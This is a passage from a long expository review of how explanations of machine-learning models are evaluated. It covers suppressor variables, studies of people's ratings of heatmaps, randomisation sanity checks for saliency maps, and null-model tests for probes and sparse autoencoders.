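| Counterfactual explanation | The smallest change of input that flips the decision | Changes X₂ slightly more than X₁ |

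Haufe and colleagues add pixel flipping, a deletion test, to the list. The SHAP row complicates Chen and colleagues' description of the observational version as true to the data. The observational version gives X₂ credit because learning X₂ after X₁ improves the estimate of Y. That improvement is a fact about the data, but not an association between X₂ and Y. Chen and colleagues' gene experiment tested whether a method shares credit among correlated genes and included no feature designed as a suppressor.

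Four of the methods that Wilming and colleagues examined gave X₂ exactly zero, and all four use the correlations in the training data. One of them, the M-plot, averages the model's output over the cases that occur with a given value of the feature. In Example A that average is the same for every value of X₂.

The property is a weak requirement in one respect. A method could have it and still highlight the watermark that misled the image classifier, because the watermark was associated with the right answer. Such an association also doesn't show that a feature causes the answer.

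The property may also be the wrong standard when features interact. Suppose that a disease appears when exactly one of two genes is active, and that each gene is active in half the population, independently of the other. Together the genes determine the disease, but neither is associated with it alone, so a method that highlighted both would violate the property. Haufe and colleagues themselves mention unknown interactions between genes among the things scientists hope explanations will reveal. In most real interactions, single genes have some association with the disease, so the conflict is rarely this sharp. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition considers one feature at a time and that interactions need a better one. They also don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the target, and it is unclear what score a slightly related one should get.

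### What an expert does with a suppressor

Suppose a doctor sees a heatmap or bar chart in which age matters a great deal to the diagnosis of a disease unrelated to age. The chart is correct about the model, and the model is the best possible one.

A doctor who knows that age is irrelevant may wrongly conclude that the model has learned something false or that the explanation method is broken. If the developers of the model in Example A removed X₂ because of such an objection, the error rate would rise from 3% to 13%. A doctor who has no firm opinion about age may instead accept the chart and wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor. Wilming and colleagues illustrate this second mistake with a blood marker whose normal level differs between the sexes. A clinician who sees that sex influences the diagnosis may infer that sex is related to the disease, or even causes it.

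The paper that introduced LIME said that doctors could make an informed decision about whether to trust a diagnosis of flu if they saw which symptoms counted for and against it. Haufe and colleagues object that this works only if experts should expect to see the highlighted symptoms, and even a careful doctor has no reason to expect a suppressor. Suppressors also undermine the four cases that Dembinsky and colleagues distinguish, which depend on whether a model relies on sensible or wrong features. A suppressor fits neither category, because it is a poor clue to the answer but still sensible for a model to rely on.

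More expertise about the disease would not help the doctor much here. The doctor needs to know that the model uses age to correct the blood pressure reading, and a single score per feature cannot show this.

### Stating the question first

Haufe and colleagues blame the problem on designing the algorithm before deciding what question its output should answer. LIME, for instance, came without a definition of which features it ought to highlight, so in effect the right features are whichever ones it highlights. Haufe and colleagues would have developers find out what users need to know, turn that into a formal problem, and then design a method. Developers would next analyse the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, leaving improvements such as robustness until last.

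Different users will probably need different kinds of explanation, because one list of scores can't answer all their questions. A regulator may ask whether a hiring model treats sex unfairly, a physician whether a model relies on something biologically irrelevant, and a developer which features are safe to drop.

Freiesleben and colleagues work through a similar procedure with school records from Portugal. Their fictional researcher wants to know how pupils' language skills relate to their mathematics skills, or formally, what mathematics grade to expect from a pupil with a given Portuguese grade, E[Y | X_p]. The researcher has a neural network that predicts mathematics grades from all the recorded attributes. None of the network's weights gives this expected grade, but the average of its predictions for pupils with that Portuguese grade does. This is the M-plot, one of the four methods that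 ignored the suppressor in Example A. It shows a strong relationship for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17, and wide error bars outside that range, where there are few pupils.

The procedure's answer is only as good as the network, and the error bars that allow for the network's own mistakes depend on the untestable assumption that training gets the answer right on average. Without further assumptions, the method finds associations, not causes. Some questions cannot be answered from the data. Haufe and colleagues cite work on one such question, what a person should change to get a better outcome. Answering it in general requires a complete causal model of the situation, which people rarely have.

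For attributions, their main example of a remedy is a method called Pattern, which comes from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). That paper begins from the needs of a surgeon who must decide where to remove brain tissue, and who therefore has to know where a function originates and not merely which signals help a computer to detect it. Pattern replaces each weight by the covariance between the feature and the model's output:

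aⱼ = Cov(Xⱼ, f(X))

In Example A, this gives X₁ a score of about 0.91. X₂ scores zero, apart from rounding, because the contribution from its correlation with X₁ cancels the contribution from its own weight (0.70 × 0.51 − 0.71 × 0.50 ≈ 0). Some brain researchers already use the method. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because parts of the brain that have no relevant signal can still receive raw weights if they help to cancel noise.

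Pattern was made for linear models, and later versions extend it to non-linear ones. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) introduces PatternLocal, which first fits a simple linear model around one input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with that simple model's output among similar training cases. PatternLocal therefore needs access to the training data, with enough cases near the input.

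These methods have a drawback that their advocates don't stress. A covariance can be large for a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one it uses, as body mass index is with waist size. So Pattern avoids highlighting suppressors but may highlight features that had no part in the calculation. When Wilming and colleagues tested two neural-network versions on small artificial images, the explanations of single images closely matched those for the whole data set and barely resembled the images being explained. Such explanations suit a scientist studying the phenomenon, but not an applicant who wants to know about one decision.

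### Is it a fault to describe only the model?

A method meant to describe a model is arguably correct to give X₂ a score of −0.71, because the model multiplies X₂ by that number. Chen and colleagues consider being true to the model the best choice for most uses, since the goal is usually to explain the model. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) similarly objects to scoring explanations by whether they highlight the object in a picture, because the true explanation depends on the model, which that comparison leaves out.

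In *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, Akhavan Rahnama (2023) describes a "blame problem" in tests that use artificial data. The model may not have learned the features that the designer planted in the data, and then a correct explanation will seem wrong. Akhavan Rahnama prefers to test methods on models simple enough to read, and to take the right answer from the model itself. For a linear model, the right answer is a score based on the weights. A non-zero score for X₂ is right by that standard but wrong by the statistical association property, even though there is no disagreement about any number in the example.

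The reply succeeds against the claim that the gradient misrepresents the model. It doesn't help a scientist who publishes the highlighted regions as a finding about the ocean, and Haufe and colleagues mostly object to that kind of use. They argue that diagnosing models, discovering new associations and choosing what to intervene on all assume that highlighted features are related to the target.

Their claim is too broad for diagnosing models. A developer looking for unused features needs only the facts about the model, but the hiring example shows that an auditor may also need facts about the data. A non-zero weight on sex might mean that the model favours men, or that it is removing a difference between the sexes from some other feature, such as a test score, so that its output does not depend on sex. The auditor has to look at the data to find out which.

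*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) argues that one need not choose, because observational Shapley values are true to both the model and the data. It splits each value into a direct effect, which comes from the feature's own place in the formula, and an indirect effect, which comes through correlated features. A reader who saw both parts would learn that body mass index has no direct effect on the mortality prediction. But a suppressor's direct effect is not zero, so the split alone wouldn't reveal that it cancels noise.

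### Different methods, different ground truths

Even people who want only to describe the model may disagree about the right answer. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) write in *Finding the right XAI method*, a guide for climate scientists, that methods built on distinct mathematical concepts would have distinct ground truths. In Example A, for instance, an input might have X₁ = 1.6 and X₂ = 0.5. The gradient ranks X₂ slightly above X₁, with magnitudes of 0.71 and 0.70. Multiplying each weight by its feature's value gives 1.12 for X₁ and −0.36 for X₂, which puts X₁ well ahead. Although the whole model is two numbers that anyone can read, the ranking depends on whether "important" means that the output is sensitive to a feature or that the feature contributed a lot to it.

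Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that the question of which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. Every method relies on choices, such as what to compare the input with and what it means for a feature to be absent, and they want authors to report these choices. The disagreements are large in practice. In a comparison they cite of six methods on four tasks, the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Computed scores can't settle such disputes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that the choice of score partly determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

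A method can still be wrong under this view. It can compute its own quantity badly, as when a program approximates Shapley values from too few samples, or it can compute a well-defined quantity that isn't the one the user asked about. If the view ruled out both errors, it would make every method right by definition, which is the circularity that Haufe and colleagues complain of in LIME.

The gradient gives the exact sensitivity of the Seattle network's forecast to the El Niño boxes. Finding how the forecast usually differs when the El Niño region is warm requires averaging over months when it was warm, including whatever the rest of the ocean was doing at the time. Whether Seattle would be warmer if the El Niño region were is a question about the Pacific, and answering it takes more than a rule for dividing up the network's output. It also requires knowledge of how the ocean and atmosphere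 work.

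## What people's ratings of explanations measure

Nobody knows how often experts approve correct climate heatmaps or how often they approve wrong ones, but researchers have measured something similar in tasks where the researchers set the right answer themselves. They ask participants how satisfying an explanation is, or how well they understand the model, and then test what participants can do with the explanation.

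### The feeling of having understood

A good explanation usually comes with a feeling of understanding. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) argues that scientists and lay people alike take this feeling as a sign that an explanation is correct, although it is a poor one. Ptolemy was confident that the earth lay at the centre of the universe. Darwin found natural selection satisfying too, so the feeling accompanies both correct and wrong explanations and doesn't distinguish them well.

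Trout traces the feeling partly to hindsight bias, the tendency to believe after an event that one saw it coming. Before President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. When asked to recall their estimates three to six months later, 84% remembered them as better than they had been. Similarly, someone who sees a finished heatmap with the El Niño region bright can easily feel that they would have predicted it. This is another reason to have experts mark the important regions before they see the heatmap.

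The other source is overconfidence. In a 1977 study, people named the more frequent causes of death in the United States and gave odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 85% to 90% of the time when they gave odds of 10,000 to 1 or more. Trout cites similar findings for physicists, economists and demographers in their own fields. The danger is that people stop looking for other explanations once they have the feeling.

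Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, agrees that the feeling of understanding is fallible but objects that Trout cites research on overconfidence in general, not studies of explanation. Other psychologists have criticised that research on theoretical and methodological grounds. De Regt read Trout as dismissing understanding from science altogether, but *Paying the Price for a Theory of Explanation* (2022) calls this a fundamental misinterpretation. Anyone judging heatmaps needs only the narrower claim that a wrong explanation can feel as convincing as a correct one.

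### The illusion of explanatory depth

Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied explanation directly. According to the account of their procedure in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, they taught participants a seven-point scale using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a can opener and a zip, and then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. Next they answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and finally read an expert's explanation.

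Ylikoski reports that participants gave their original knowledge a much lower rating after each of these steps. Many were shocked by how little they had known. People judged their knowledge of facts, film plots and procedures such as cooking pasta much more accurately. Because this overestimation is specific to explanations, the finding does not depend on the general overconfidence research that Ylikoski distrusts.

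Several of the causes Keil suggests would apply to someone looking at a heatmap. People confuse what they can see with what they know, so a viewer may feel that they understand the Seattle network while the heatmap is on the screen, but be unable to say what it would forecast for a new month. Insight at one level can also feel like insight at the next level down, so knowing that the network uses the tropical Pacific feels like knowing how. People also find it hard to test their own understanding, because it isn't obvious when an explanation is complete.

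*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how well they understand how a device works may answer an easier question, how well they can operate it. Likewise, a participant who agrees with "I understand how the AI works" may mean only that they can read the colours. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also feel they already know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, especially if they regard the source as an authority.

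Ylikoski defines understanding as an ability, which people show by controlling something, predicting what it will do or explaining it to others. By this definition, a person's rating of an explanation is at most a guess about their own ability, which researchers can check. Forward simulation tests only the ability to predict.

### Ratings of heatmaps that are partly wrong

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, made this comparison while controlling exactly how correct the explanations were. They recruited 200 people online in the UK and the US, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Participants saw 200-point curves that rose and fell at random. The researchers had inserted a 30-point peak (Class A) or valley (Class B) somewhere in each curve. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants could not easily find the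 inserted one by eye.

A heatmap over the curve showed which part the AI had supposedly used. There was no AI, and the researchers set each "decision" by the inserted feature, so they knew the correct explanation. They made less correct heatmaps by sliding the highlighted region sideways until it overlapped the feature by 85%, 70% or 55%. At 70% overlap, the region was nine points out of place. Colours and smoothness stayed the same, so a wrong heatmap looked much like a correct one.

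Each participant saw heatmaps of only one level of correctness. In 20 training trials, they predicted the AI's decision and then learned what it was. In 20 test trials, they still had the heatmap but got no feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Even a fully correct heatmap showed only where the feature was, and participants had to work out that peaks meant one class and valleys the other.

| Correctness of heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy on test trials | Standard deviation | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
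| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and Baer and colleagues ruled out a drop of ten points or more between 70% and 55%. They could not tell whether accuracy was lower at 85% than at 100%. The estimated loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7. They suspect a threshold somewhere between 70% and 100%, below which hardly anyone learned to predict the AI. Nobody in the two lowest groups got more than 75% right.

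Fully correct heatmaps helped only some people. Of the 51 participants who saw them, 23 got at least 80% right, while many others stayed near chance.

As the heatmaps became less correct, the ratings fell much less than performance did. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of participants agreed that they understood how the AI works. This fell to 40% when the heatmaps were 70% correct, and to 37% when they were 55% correct, where most people did little better than guessing.

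These percentages allow a rough version of the earlier calculation about expert approval. Participants with fully correct heatmaps were about 1.6 times as likely to say they understood as those with the worst ones. If a heatmap is equally likely to be either kind, one participant's agreement raises the probability that it is fully correct from 50% to 61%. The ratio of 1.6 is much closer to the 1.25 of the hypothetical undiscerning experts than to the 4.5 of the discerning ones, but the groups are small, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 2.4. The statement was also about the participants' own understanding rather than the heatmap, although researchers often use such answers as evidence that an explanation is good.

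### When ratings track performance

Participants rated five statements adapted from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a widely used questionnaire that, according to Baer and colleagues, has never been psychometrically validated. Answers to the five statements correlated strongly with each other, at 0.65 to 0.83, but their correlations with accuracy, averaged over the four groups, were at most 0.24. The statements therefore seem to measure a single thing, which is mostly not the ability to predict the AI.

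The average combines groups with different results. Correlations between ratings and accuracy ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 in the group shown fully correct heatmaps, but were mostly close to zero in the other groups. The exceptions were the correlations for helpfulness ratings, 0.25 in the 85% group and 0.22 in the 55% group, which Baer and colleagues attributed to chance.

The two lowest groups provide less evidence about ratings than they appear to. If everyone had guessed on all 20 trials, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the observed 13.1 and 12.5 are barely larger. People in these groups therefore differed little in skill, so there was little for their ratings to track. The 85% group is more informative because some of its members did predict well. Baer and colleagues also observe that the ratings in this group gave little indication of which members those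 were.

This part of the analysis was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed to it beforehand. With about 50 people per group, a correlation of 0.28 is not reliably different from zero. A correlation of 0.43 is harder to dismiss, although it is the highest of five.

If the pattern is real, ratings are informative about understanding only when the explanation is fully correct, which is a problem for scientists who don't know whether it is. Baer and colleagues knew which heatmaps were fully correct because they had made them. A climate scientist who asks colleagues to rate the Seattle heatmap doesn't know whether it is correct, and may be collecting the ratings to find out. But the scientist would already have to know that to tell whether the ratings are informative. High ratings don't show that the heatmap is correct, since more than a third of the people with the worst heatmaps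 also felt that they understood.

Even when the heatmaps were fully correct, the ratings did little to identify the people who had not understood. Among the 28 participants who scored below 80%, the correlations lay between −0.15 and 0.10. Baer and colleagues advise caution because the split is based on the same scores it is meant to explain, and both groups are small.

Better measures of understanding did not fully agree with each other either. Of the 23 participants who scored at least 80% with correct heatmaps, 12 could describe the AI's rule, 9 described a wrong one and 2 described none. Some of those 11 may have understood the rule but been unable to put it into words, while others may have learned to work with the heatmap despite holding a false theory of the AI. In the lower groups, a participant could describe accurately what the heatmap highlighted, such as a trend beside the peak,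 and be wrong about what the AI used, and a scientist with a misplaced heatmap could publish the same mistake.

The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the worse heatmaps misled people or merely failed to help. Sliding a region sideways is also only one kind of error, and real methods may produce others. The imaginary AI always decided correctly, so an explanation that was correct about the model was also correct about the world, and participants never had to interpret a suppressor variable.

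### Explanations with nothing in them

If ratings depend so little on correctness, an explanation with no content might do as well as a real one. In 1978, the psychologists Langer, Blank and Chanowitz used the term "placebic" for information that has the form of a reason but adds nothing. Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2019, using a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reports that the placebic explanations increased trust and perceived understandability about as much as real ones did, but notes that the study was small.

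Shymanski and colleagues expected almost any coherent explanation to leave people more satisfied than no explanation. In their abstract, they present this as demonstrated, but they did not find it in their experiment.

Shymanski and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to solve chess puzzles. The puzzles involved forks, in which one piece attacks two others, and pins, in which a piece can't safely move because it shields a more valuable one. In up to ten practice puzzles, an assistant recommended the right move whenever a participant made a mistake. One group received only the recommendation. Another also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received an "actionable" explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." All participants then tried up to five test puzzles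 without help.

The score for each puzzle was 1/√(moves × seconds), so quick solutions with few mistakes scored highest.

| Explanations received | Practice score | Test score | People who answered the survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 29 |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 32 |
| Actionable | 0.126 | 0.129 | 35 |

Every puzzle needed two moves. Someone who solved one without a mistake would score 0.129 if it took 30 seconds and 0.102 if it took 48 seconds. The advantage of actionable over placebic explanations on the test was statistically significant (p = 0.024), but their advantage over no explanation was not.

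In the survey, the groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50), their satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.85) or how much they thought the assistant explained (p = 0.21). If anything, people given no explanations were the most satisfied, and those given actionable explanations thought the assistant explained less. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that their interface caused this, because it blurred the rest of the screen whenever a message appeared and may have annoyed the people who received more messages.

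So the study doesn't support the idea that explanations of any quality raise satisfaction. It does give some evidence that a researcher who relied on the survey would have missed a difference in what people had learned. Shymanski and colleagues also conclude that placebic and actionable explanations were equally satisfying, but a study with groups this small would often fail to detect a difference of less than about 0.7 standard deviations. The test result is not very firm either, since it uses only the 208 of 371 attempts left after the researchers removed those that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. The researchers also wrote every explanation themselves, so the experiment tested kinds of text and not a method for explaining models.

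People do react to some bad explanations. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which explanations that went against people's expectations made them think the model was less accurate. Baer and colleagues list studies in which incorrect explanations increased trust and others in which nonsensical ones reduced it. These results are consistent if people rate an explanation lower when it contradicts something they believe. Telling people that a recommended move is advantageous doesn't contradict any belief, and Baer's misplaced heatmaps didn't either, because participants had no beliefs about the curves.

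Explanations can also affect whether people follow advice. Haufe and colleagues quote a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that people "will accept the AI's recommendation, regardless of its correctness". Baer and colleagues more cautiously say that explanations can increase reliance on an AI whether or not it is right. They also cite studies in which explanations reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions. When people accept a forecast more readily because it has a heatmap attached, their acceptance is partly a response to the presence of an explanation and is weak evidence about its content.

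### Useful, faithful and well liked

Computed scores, an alternative to ratings, have not been a good guide to what helps people. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022), Colin, Fel and colleagues tested six attribution methods on 1,150 online participants, of whom about 240 per task passed the screening. They trained people to predict an image classifier's output in three rounds of five examples each, with or without heatmaps. After each round, participants predicted the output for seven new images without heatmaps, so to do well they had to have learned something general about the model.

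One classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. By the last round, people trained without heatmaps correctly predicted its output 63% of the time, and those trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps did so 84% of the time. The classifier had misclassified half of the examples, so people couldn't reliably predict its output just by recognising the animal. Heatmaps helped less with a classifier that sorted leaves into two plant families. None of the six heatmap methods helped with a third classifier, which often confused two species of fox.

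Colin and colleagues then compared usefulness with scores on a deletion test. The methods that did best on the deletion test were not the most useful, and for the huskies and leaves some of them were among the least useful. The visual similarity of the two classes' highlighted regions predicted failure better than the deletion scores did. A heatmap shows which parts of an image the model used but not what it detected there, and knowing that it used the ears is little help if both foxes have similar ears. This may also partly explain why so many of Baer's participants failed with fully correct heatmaps.

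Correctness mattered in Baer's experiment and hardly at all in Colin's, but the six methods in Colin's 2022 study also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden an effect of correctness. Baer and colleagues raise this objection and add that the computed scores in such comparisons often differ only slightly. The two experiments also measured correctness differently, Colin's with a deletion score and Baer's by overlap with a known answer.

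As a control resembling a placebo, Colin and colleagues showed some participants heatmaps of whatever stood out visually in the picture, made without using the classifier. These participants did slightly worse than those with no heatmap in two of the three tasks and slightly better in the third. Explanations with no information about the model may satisfy people, but these heatmaps did not teach participants much about it.

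The study collected no satisfaction ratings. Baer and colleagues describe another study, by Kares and colleagues, that compared three heatmap methods using people's ratings, people's performance and computed scores. The best method depended on which measure was used. The method that people like most is therefore not always the one that helps them most, and neither necessarily has the best score.

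### Whether experts judge better

Most participants in these experiments were lay people recruited online, and they could partly solve many of the tasks unaided. In the leaf task, people without heatmaps correctly predicted the classifier's output 70% to 79% of the time. Baer and colleagues mention an image study by Nguyen and colleagues in which participants often succeeded even though the heatmaps highlighted the wrong places, apparently because they could recognise the object themselves. Climate scientists, by contrast, know a great deal about their subject and are working on a problem whose answer nobody knows.

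Some evidence suggests that expertise protects people from wrong explanations. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with the help of an AI whose explanations were sometimes deliberately wrong. According to Baer and colleagues' summary, the wrong explanations made people less accurate, especially non-experts. A birdwatcher can ignore an explanation that doesn't fit the bird in the picture. This supports the view that experts approve fewer wrong explanations than non-experts, at least when they can check the explanation against something they can see.

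In a medical example of this kind of check from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on the same patch of tissue the radiologist considered cancerous. That approval is informative to the extent that the radiologist is good at finding cancer. An oceanographer looking at the weak Indian Ocean signal in the European winter forecasts has no equally dependable judgement to compare it with.

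Research on self-knowledge is less favourable to experts. *The Curse of Expertise* (2016) reports that expertise makes people more confident that they can explain things, and that they are surprised by the gaps when they try. People with more education judged their understanding accurately on most subjects but overrated it on topics related to their own field of study. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) describes lay people's explanations as coarse and full of gaps, and reports recent views that professional scientists may not be so different. Keil argues that science still succeeds because scientists learn to draw on understanding they don't have themselves.

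Ylikoski gives reasons to expect the illusion among scientists, as hypotheses still to be tested. Journals have detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialities whose understanding they can't assess. Rozenblit and Keil could show their participants an expert's explanation of a zip, but a scientist at the edge of a field has no such standard to compare with.

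None of this measures how well scientists judge heatmaps. A scientist could overrate their ability to explain ocean currents without approving a wrong heatmap of them. Baer and colleagues leave open whether expertise would make up for incorrect explanations or amplify their effects.

Feedback may explain the difference between birds and oceans. Trout mentions an experiment in which people stopped being overconfident after receiving persistent, specially prepared feedback on their judgements, and says that scientists get nothing like it. Birdwatchers get some, because they can look a bird up or ask someone who knows. A climatologist who approves a heatmap usually never finds out whether it was correct, so years of looking at heatmaps could increase confidence without improving judgement. Useful practice would require heatmaps already known to be right or wrong.

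## Convincing explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Researchers rarely have a heatmap they know is right, but they can easily make a network that has learned nothing by giving the Seattle network random weights and not training it. This untrained network will still turn an ocean map into a forecast, and an explanation method will still produce a heatmap for that forecast. If that heatmap looks like the trained network's, neither can be showing what the network learned from training.

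A model known to contain nothing worth explaining is called a null model. It does the job of a placebo in a drug trial:

1. Run the explanation method on the trained model.
2. Run it with the same settings on the null model, preferably on several with different random weights.
3. Measure how similar the explanations are. If they are nearly alike, distrust the method on questions about what the model learned.

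The rule that multiplies each box's anomaly by the network's sensitivity to it could easily produce a convincing explanation of an untrained network. In such a network the sensitivities are random and, on average, equally large everywhere, so differences in score between regions come from the anomalies. If the tropical Pacific is 2 degrees too warm and other waters are 0.3 degrees off, boxes in the tropical Pacific will score nearly seven times as high as the rest. A climatologist would recognise El Niño and might well approve the explanation. The last step of the Seattle study's method ignores the anomalies, so an untrained copy of that network should produce random speckle.

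### The 2018 tests

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced this control for heatmaps of image classifiers. They took a large network trained on photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output to the input, recomputing the heatmap after each stage. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. That network could only guess the labels of new images, so its heatmaps can't reflect any real relation between images and labels.

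The plain gradient passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, the method that helped people predict the husky classifier. Guided backpropagation failed. It computes the gradient but discards negative values at each step on the way back, which gives cleaner pictures. Those pictures stayed almost the same no matter how many layers were randomized. When the network was trained on shuffled labels, the pictures changed but still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which looks sensible.

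Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In its explanation of a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline remained visible after several stages of randomisation. The ranking of pixels by brightness also stayed similar, but when Adebayo and colleagues accounted for whether each pixel counted for or against the answer, the correlation fell to about zero almost immediately. The method multiplies by the input, as in the El Niño example, so it keeps the input's shape.

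They also ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model. Its pictures looked very much like those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who knows that the answer is "bird" and sees the outline of a bird can easily take the outline for an explanation.

### What a pass or a failure means

Passing a randomization test shows that an explanation depends on what the network learned, but not that the explanation is right. A program that used the network's weights only to seed a random-number generator, and then coloured the map at random, would pass perfectly, because any change to the weights would change the whole map. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that pure noise gets very nearly the best score on one common measure of similarity. They think this helps explain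 why gradients, which are noisy in deep networks, do so well on these tests. The gradient also passes while giving a large score to a suppressor variable. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

A failure is also harder to interpret than it first appears. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that many test images contain a single centred object. An untrained network may respond to the object because nothing else is there, and a trained network should respond to it too, so two similar heatmaps may both be correct. They therefore built tasks in which the right heatmap would differ between the two networks. In one, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network,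 but highlighted both for an untrained one. They support this with example pictures, the kind of evidence the control was meant to replace, although here they knew the right answer.

Binder and colleagues add that randomising from the output downwards leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to grass, nothing built on top of them can, and a correct heatmap will leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, its outputs still correlated strongly with the originals, so a correct explanation should hardly have changed. Guided backpropagation also clearly beat the plain gradient in a deletion test that blurred the highlighted regions. Binder and colleagues would use randomisation only as a yes-or-no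 test, not to rank methods. Their objection has less force once every layer is random, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation's heatmaps were unchanged even then.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the test's results also depend on how the random weights are drawn. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for the SplitLRP method after randomising a network's last three layers. It attributes this to those layers having little effect on how the method distributes credit, and treats the test as one diagnostic among several.

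*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies integrated gradients to a network that forecasts global weather and to five versions of it with random weights. It also compares the random versions with each other as a baseline. For Hurricane Laura, the trained network's heatmaps were always less similar to the random networks' heatmaps than the random networks' heatmaps were to one another. Tests on 100 other forecasts were consistent with this. The heatmaps also had almost no spatial similarity to the input maps, so the method was not simply reproducing its input.

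### The dead salmon

In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested thousands of small regions separately and did not correct for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise give about 500 positive results.

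*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has similar problems, some of which no such correction would remove. Besides heatmaps, it lists several methods that have produced plausible results on random networks:

- Probes are small classifiers that try to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal numbers.
- Sparse autoencoders break those numbers down into patterns that people can name.
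- Circuit discovery looks for a small part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour.
- Causal abstraction tries to match the network's internals to a simple algorithm.

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against alternatives. Researchers would score the explanation of the trained network, for instance by a probe's accuracy, and then repeat the whole analysis on *B* null models. The p-value is

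*p* = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high) / (*B* + 1)

With 20 null models the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small set can reach the usual threshold.

The paper tries this on probes. In BERT, an older language model, probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not reliably better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Probes for parts of speech reliably beat those on the random copies only in the middle layers. A third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The model's raw representations of the words already accounted for about 45% of the variation, and passing them through random layers reduced this to 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than that, so this finding held, though the effect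 was smaller than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

The sentiment probes detected real information in the random networks. It came from words in the reviews, such as "awful", and random layers preserve much of it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the networks had learned to compute sentiment.

### Readable features from random numbers

The same distinction matters for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers by combining a few patterns at a time from a long list. Researchers call these patterns features and hope that each stands for a concept. A language model writes a description of a feature based on texts that activate it. The description scores well if a language model can use it to predict which words activate the feature.

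*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares autoencoders trained on language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with autoencoders trained on randomised versions of those models. In many settings, descriptions of the two sets of features scored about equally well, although the gap was wider for small models. However, features from the random models mostly responded to one word or a few, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder may be describing a random network accurately, because language has a structure that random layers preserve. A high score therefore shows that a feature is easy to describe, which can be true even if the network has learned nothing.

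Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised part of the autoencoder instead.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoder | Fully trained autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuilding the internal numbers | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts in single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
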